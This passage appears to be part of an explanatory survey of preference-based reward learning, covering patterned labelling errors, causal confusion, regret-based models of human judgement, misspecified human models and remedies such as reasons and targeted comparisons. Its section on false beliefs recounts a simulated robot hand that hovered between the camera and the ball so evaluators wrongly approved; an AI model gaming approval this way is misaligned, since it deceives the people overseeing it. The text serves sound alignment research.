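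A direct test would take little compute in the small grid worlds that Brown and colleagues used for Bayesian REX. An experimenter could flip a known share of the labels, recompute the posterior, and count how often a policy's true return falls below the 5th percentile of its posterior return distribution. With correct modelling, this should happen about 5% of the time. Comparing swapped neighbours, independent flips and misplaced demonstrations at the same error rate would also show how much the result depends on the type of error.

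## When labelling errors follow a pattern

Extra labels can overcome random errors if the person labels each pair correctly more often than not, because correct labels eventually outnumber wrong ones. But when errors are tied to a particular feature, the person may mislabel some pairs most of the time, and asking again about those pairs adds more wrong labels than correct ones.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner watches the runs through a camera that doesn't show puddles. They dislike puddles as much as ever, but they can only judge by deliveries, so they rank the runs B, C, A, D. An accidental swap of A and C would produce the same ranking, but someone who did that would probably get the pair right next time, while this owner will keep repeating the mistake.

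A careless owner, by contrast, sees the puddles but records 29% of answers backwards. Both owners otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2, and each compares A, B and C many times. The learner assumes β = 2 and no recording errors.

| | Owner who can't see puddles | Careless owner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on B–A | 6% | 37% |
| Wrong on A–C | 80% | 37% |
| Wrong on B–C | 20% | 31% |
| Wrong overall | 35% | 35% |
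| Typical effect of three labels on the odds of W1 against W2 | divided by 2.7 | multiplied by 3.4 |

After 30 labels from the careless owner, the odds are typically about 180,000 to one in favour of W1, the true candidate. After the same number from the owner who can't see puddles, they are about 19,000 to one against W1, and W2, which ignores puddles, has a posterior above 99%. Allowing for a 10% mistake rate slows the fall in W1's odds to a factor of 2.2 for every three labels but doesn't stop it, because a single mistake rate can't account for one pair being mislabelled 80% of the time. More labels of this kind can't help, because apart from a slightly lower β, an owner who can't see puddles answers exactly like one who doesn't mind them.

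Some patterns of error do less damage. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a rater who struggles to tell good runs from bad when a certain feature varies a lot. If the rater guesses on these hard pairs, repeated answers will split evenly. Such answers waste effort and can distort the weights, but they don't consistently favour the worse run.

### Correct labels and a wrong reward

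A learner can also infer the wrong reward even when every label is right, by rewarding something that merely accompanies what the person wants. This problem is known as causal confusion.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied reward misidentification in simulated tasks. The tasks included reaching a target with a jointed arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, they took a well-trained policy, replaced anything from none to all of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 runs. A program compared every pair of runs by true return, which gave 52,326 correct labels. They trained a neural-network reward on these labels, then trained policies on that reward.

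| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the feeding runs, the spoon approached from in front of the face. The learned reward therefore favoured moving the spoon further in that direction rather than closer to the mouth, and the robot carried it past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The reaching arm learned to spin because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings, and spinning produced speeds absent from the recordings. The new test pairs came from the same kind of recordings, so the accuracy figures did not reveal these problems. All three learned rewards gave the bad policies higher returns than the good ones, so poor policy training did not cause the failures.

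More labels helped in some tasks much more than in others. Increasing the number of labels from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in scratching. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the learned reward no longer clearly favoured the bad policy once there were 7,140 labels. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

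In causal confusion, unlike mislabelling, the true reward fits every label, but the learner has found another that fits nearly as well. A comparison that separates the two features can expose the wrong reward. In the feeding task, that comparison could include a run that ends behind the patient's head. The same remedy can backfire when labelling errors follow a pattern. For the delivery robot, the pair that best separates deliveries from puddles is A–C, which the owner who can't see puddles usually gets wrong.

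Labelling errors and irrelevant features can compound each other's effects. When Tien and colleagues used a simulated rater with β = 1, only about 3% of the labels were wrong and accuracy on new pairs stayed high, but these errors combined with irrelevant features made the policies perform much worse. For the feeding task, they also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards, where 0 means equivalent. On the recorded behaviour, the reward learned from noisy labels was slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the behaviour that arose during policy training, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

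Leaving out relevant features also did harm. When Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the learner, feeding success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so the robot failed because the learner could not work out the reward.

### Judging decisions instead of results

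Whether a label counts as a mistake depends on what the learner takes it to mean. Most methods assume that people compare the total reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people often judge clips differently. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, since nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

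Their alternative is that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the reward lost through poor decisions. If actions have predictable results,

regret = V*(start) − [return + V*(end)],

where V* is the most reward that the robot could still collect from a given state. The last term covers hoped-for outcomes, because a clip that ends in a promising position has less regret. When results depend on luck, the full version of the model ignores the luck and counts only the quality of the decisions. Buying a lottery ticket is then a bad decision even if the ticket wins, whereas under the return model the winning clip looks excellent.

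To compare the regret and return models, Knox and colleagues taught online workers the payoffs of a game in which a van crosses a grid. The van earned 50 for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. After comprehension checks, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average log loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the return model, against 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of 57%, and the return model 54%. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more.

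The choice of model mattered less for the resulting policies. With about 180 labels or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, while with fewer than 100 labels the regret model did so more often. However, this comparison favours the return model, because Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data specifically to help it. Without those labels, it did worse than a random policy.

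A learner that assumes preferences reflect return when they reflect regret can still behave well, at least at first. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. An action's optimal advantage is its expected return minus that of the best available action, so it is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. Regret is the sum of these losses. With a flexible enough reward model and plenty of labels, the learner fits the optimal advantage and treats it as a reward. A policy that maximises it still picks the best actions in the original environment.

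The learned reward may mislead when the environment changes. Stepping towards a short cut is a good decision only while the short cut is open. If someone blocked it, the learned reward would still favour that step, even though the step no longer served the owner's unchanged values.

### False beliefs about the robot

To judge a decision, a person needs some idea of what the robot will do next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) therefore replace the optimal policy in the regret model with the policy the person believes the robot will follow. For example, a short road along a cliff is a sensible choice for a self-driving car that drives perfectly, but a terrible one if the car sometimes swerves. Someone who overestimates how well the car drives will prefer the cliff road, and the car may learn to take it.

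Dandekar and colleagues simulated this on a 7×7 grid with a reward of 200 for reaching the goal, −200 for entering either of two cliff squares, and −1 for each step. The robot took a random action some fraction of the time, and a simulated rater labelled runs according to a belief about that fraction. When the robot never acted randomly, it averaged 7.9 with a rater who knew this, and between 1.7 and 3.5 with raters who thought it less reliable. When it acted randomly half the time, it averaged −7.4 with a rater who knew this and −8.5 with one who thought it never acted randomly. The correct belief gave the best result at three of the four rates of random action tested.

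They also proved a limit on the loss in a simplified setting with error-free comparisons of single steps. If the person's belief about an action's value is off by δ, the policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, an error of 1 can lead to a loss of up to 20.

Dandekar and colleagues then had people compare 15 pairs of driving videos. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Each group had 46 people after attention checks. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), although the effect was small. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the result may not apply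 to ordinary labels.

People can also be wrong about what the robot has already done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. When the hand was between the camera and the ball, it sometimes looked as if it were holding the ball, and evaluators approved. These errors are especially harmful because training rewards the behaviour that causes them. A robot that optimises for approval will hover in front of the ball more often, so later comparisons will include more of these misleading views.

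### How much a wrong model of the person matters

No model of human judgement is perfect, so it matters how fast the inferred reward deteriorates as the model gets worse. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one alarming result and one reassuring one about rewards inferred from demonstrations by maximum likelihood.

In any task with continuous actions, a small error in the model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any assumed model, any dataset and any margin of modelling error, however small, there is some demonstrator within that margin for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its largest possible value. Every action in the dataset is also the one that this demonstrator was most likely to take.

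The proof alters the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. For example, under one particular reward, the demonstrator might be vastly more likely to choose actions within a tiny interval around an observed action. The interval is so narrow that the altered model hardly differs from the original overall, but the likelihood of the data depends entirely on the demonstrator's behaviour inside it. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice.

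The reassuring result requires the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, it must have a single peak and curve downwards at a rate of at least c in every direction. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

(2/c) × the average error of the model,

where the average runs over the states that the demonstrator visits, and the model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Halving the model's error therefore halves the limit. The condition usually holds if raising the reward for an option never makes people less likely to choose it, though Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where it fails. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the limit, so collecting more won't reduce it.

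Their experiments agreed with the reassuring result. They simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, who underestimated randomness, who misjudged the power of a spacecraft's engines or who were still learning. In each case, the reward error grew at most in proportion to the model's error. They also recorded ten people playing a moon-landing game and trained a program to imitate them. As the learner's model moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the reward error fell. However, in each test the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, so it could not confuse one feature's weight with another's.

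The alarming result doesn't carry over directly to preference labels, which have only two possible values. In the Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards, the information matrix gives the curvature of the log-likelihood. If the comparisons barely separate two features, the log-likelihood is nearly flat along the direction that trades one feature's weight against the other's, and a slight error in the model of the person can change the estimated weights a lot. This helps explain why correlated features and labelling errors do more damage together than separately.

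*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) derives a related limit for preferences when the learner, instead of the rater, has a partial view and must estimate the hidden state. One part of the reward error vanishes as comparisons accumulate, but more comparisons don't reduce another part, which depends on the accuracy of the learner's model of the environment.

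### Asking for reasons

One remedy is to ask people why they prefer a run. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, attach a short written reason to each label. A language model converts the reason into a direction in the space the learner uses to represent runs. The method then splits the reward into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training makes the first part account for the preference and, in the stricter version, pushes the remainder towards being equal for both runs.

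One experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. For the test, the colours were swapped. On the picking task, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward ordered 54% of the test pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. Training on both tasks together raised this to 60%, and adding reasons raised it to 82%. When only a quarter of the pairs had reasons, accuracy was still 78%.

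In the same experiment, increasing the number of labels per task from 200 to 2,000 improved the competing methods only marginally, while the stricter version of Hwang and colleagues' method reached 91%. With four training tasks, however, it was slightly less accurate than the competing methods on pulling. Programs supplied all the labels and reasons, and in the cube tasks the stated reason was always the right one, whereas people's reasons may be vague or wrong.

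A reason identifies the feature behind a preference, but it doesn't correct what the person believes about that feature. The owner who can't see puddles would explain C ≻ A by saying that C made more deliveries, which supports the wrong reward. Checking the reasons can still expose a false belief. If the owner adds that "both runs stayed dry", the learner can tell that the owner missed the puddles.

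### Breaking up correlations

Another remedy is to choose comparisons in which the features no longer vary together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain that when two features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, separating their effects takes large amounts of passively collected data. They recommend intervening on one feature at a time. They also warn that labellers' preferences can be related to the questions they ask. With language models, for example, medical experts tend to ask specialised questions and to like detailed, technical answers, so a learner could wrongly infer that everyone likes jargon.

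In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds with misleading correlations. In some, the robot carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. The water is calm when the robot stops at the goal, so a learner may reward calm water, which the robot can get by stopping anywhere. Their method keeps a sorted list of runs, picks the unsorted run whose position would be most informative, and finds that position with a few comparisons. It then uses that position to derive preference labels between that run and every other run in the list.

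Chen and colleagues' method had a higher average return than ordinary preference learning in all six worlds, with the same number of comparisons. In a world with lava, the averages were 17.7 and 8.7. Ordinary learning's results varied far more there because it sometimes did well and sometimes learned the wrong feature. Each method was trained only five times, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Their method may also be sensitive to labelling errors, since a single wrong answer can misplace a run in the list.

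Asking about the robot's latest behaviour is a simpler way to get new comparisons, but it didn't solve the problem in a preliminary test by Tien and colleagues. They repeatedly added labels on runs from the current policy and continued training for 50 rounds. The policy still performed badly, even though the reward predicted labels well.

### Modelling what the person believes

If the person's belief about what happened is known, the learner can attach the label to that belief instead of to the actual run. Lang and Forré describe each trajectory by a list of feature strengths, and each observation by the strengths the person believes are present. The person's approval is the reward weights multiplied by the believed strengths. In the robot-hand example, the learner would treat the approval as evidence for grasping the ball, not for hovering in front of it.

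For the owner who can't see puddles, the learner would replace the difference vector for C ≻ A, (1, 2), with (1, 0). The label then carries no information about puddles, so W1 and W3, which give puddles opposite weights, remain equally likely however many labels arrive. The learner still can't identify the right reward, but it no longer assigns high probability to the wrong one, and its uncertainty lets someone see that the owner needs a better camera.

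If the camera showed half the courtyard, the learner could work out the puddle weight from the puddles the owner saw. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity about returns disappears if the person's beliefs, across all observations, cover the combinations of features that can occur. Their work is purely theoretical, and they assume that the learner knows the person's beliefs or can represent them with a sufficiently flexible model. They suggest building such a model from a large pre-trained AI system but have not tested the idea.

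It may be easier to correct raters' beliefs about the robot. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about its known limitations and regularly showing them its current behaviour. Their driving study shows that a short video can shift preferences, but they did not train a policy on the resulting labels.

If people judge by regret, the learner can use the regret model as its likelihood. This requires the optimal values under every candidate reward, so it brings back the planning that Bradley–Terry methods avoid. Knox and colleagues reduced the computation by calculating the expected feature totals of a set of policies in advance, then using the best policy's value under each candidate reward to estimate the optimal value.

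### Telling patterned errors from random ones

Most preference datasets contain one label per pair, which is not enough to show whether errors follow a pattern. A better dataset would include repeated labels on the same pairs, from the same person and from others. Suppose people are wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are random and the pairs equally hard, someone who gets a pair wrong has a 20% chance of getting it wrong again, but if the error comes from a stable misconception, the chance is close to 100%. The repeats should come days later, with the two clips in swapped positions, so that a remembered answer or a habit of picking one side isn't mistaken for a misconception. An error rate clearly above 50% on any pair would be strong evidence of a pattern. Published vote totals for each pair would help settle whether the crowd workers in the Atari experiments shared misconceptions.

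Researchers could also compare pairs that have the same gap in return but differ in other features. For example, B–A and A–C both have a gap of 0.71. The careless owner gets each wrong 37% of the time, whereas the owner who can't see puddles gets B–A wrong 6% of the time and A–C wrong 80% of the time. Detecting smaller differences takes more data. For an 80% chance of distinguishing error rates of 20% and 35%, an experimenter would need about 140 independent labels on each kind of pair.

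To find the cause, the experimenter could change one thing at a time and ask people to label the clips again. If the labels change when people see a second camera angle, that suggests their first view was partial. If they change when the clip runs a few seconds longer, people were probably judging by what they expected to happen next. If they change after people watch a video of the robot's typical performance, people were probably judging by their beliefs about its abilities. These tests require a known true reward, which an experimenter can provide by teaching participants the payoffs, as Knox and colleagues did. In a real household nobody knows the true reward, so researchers would have to rely on repeated labels, the reasons people give, and how the labels change when people are shown more.
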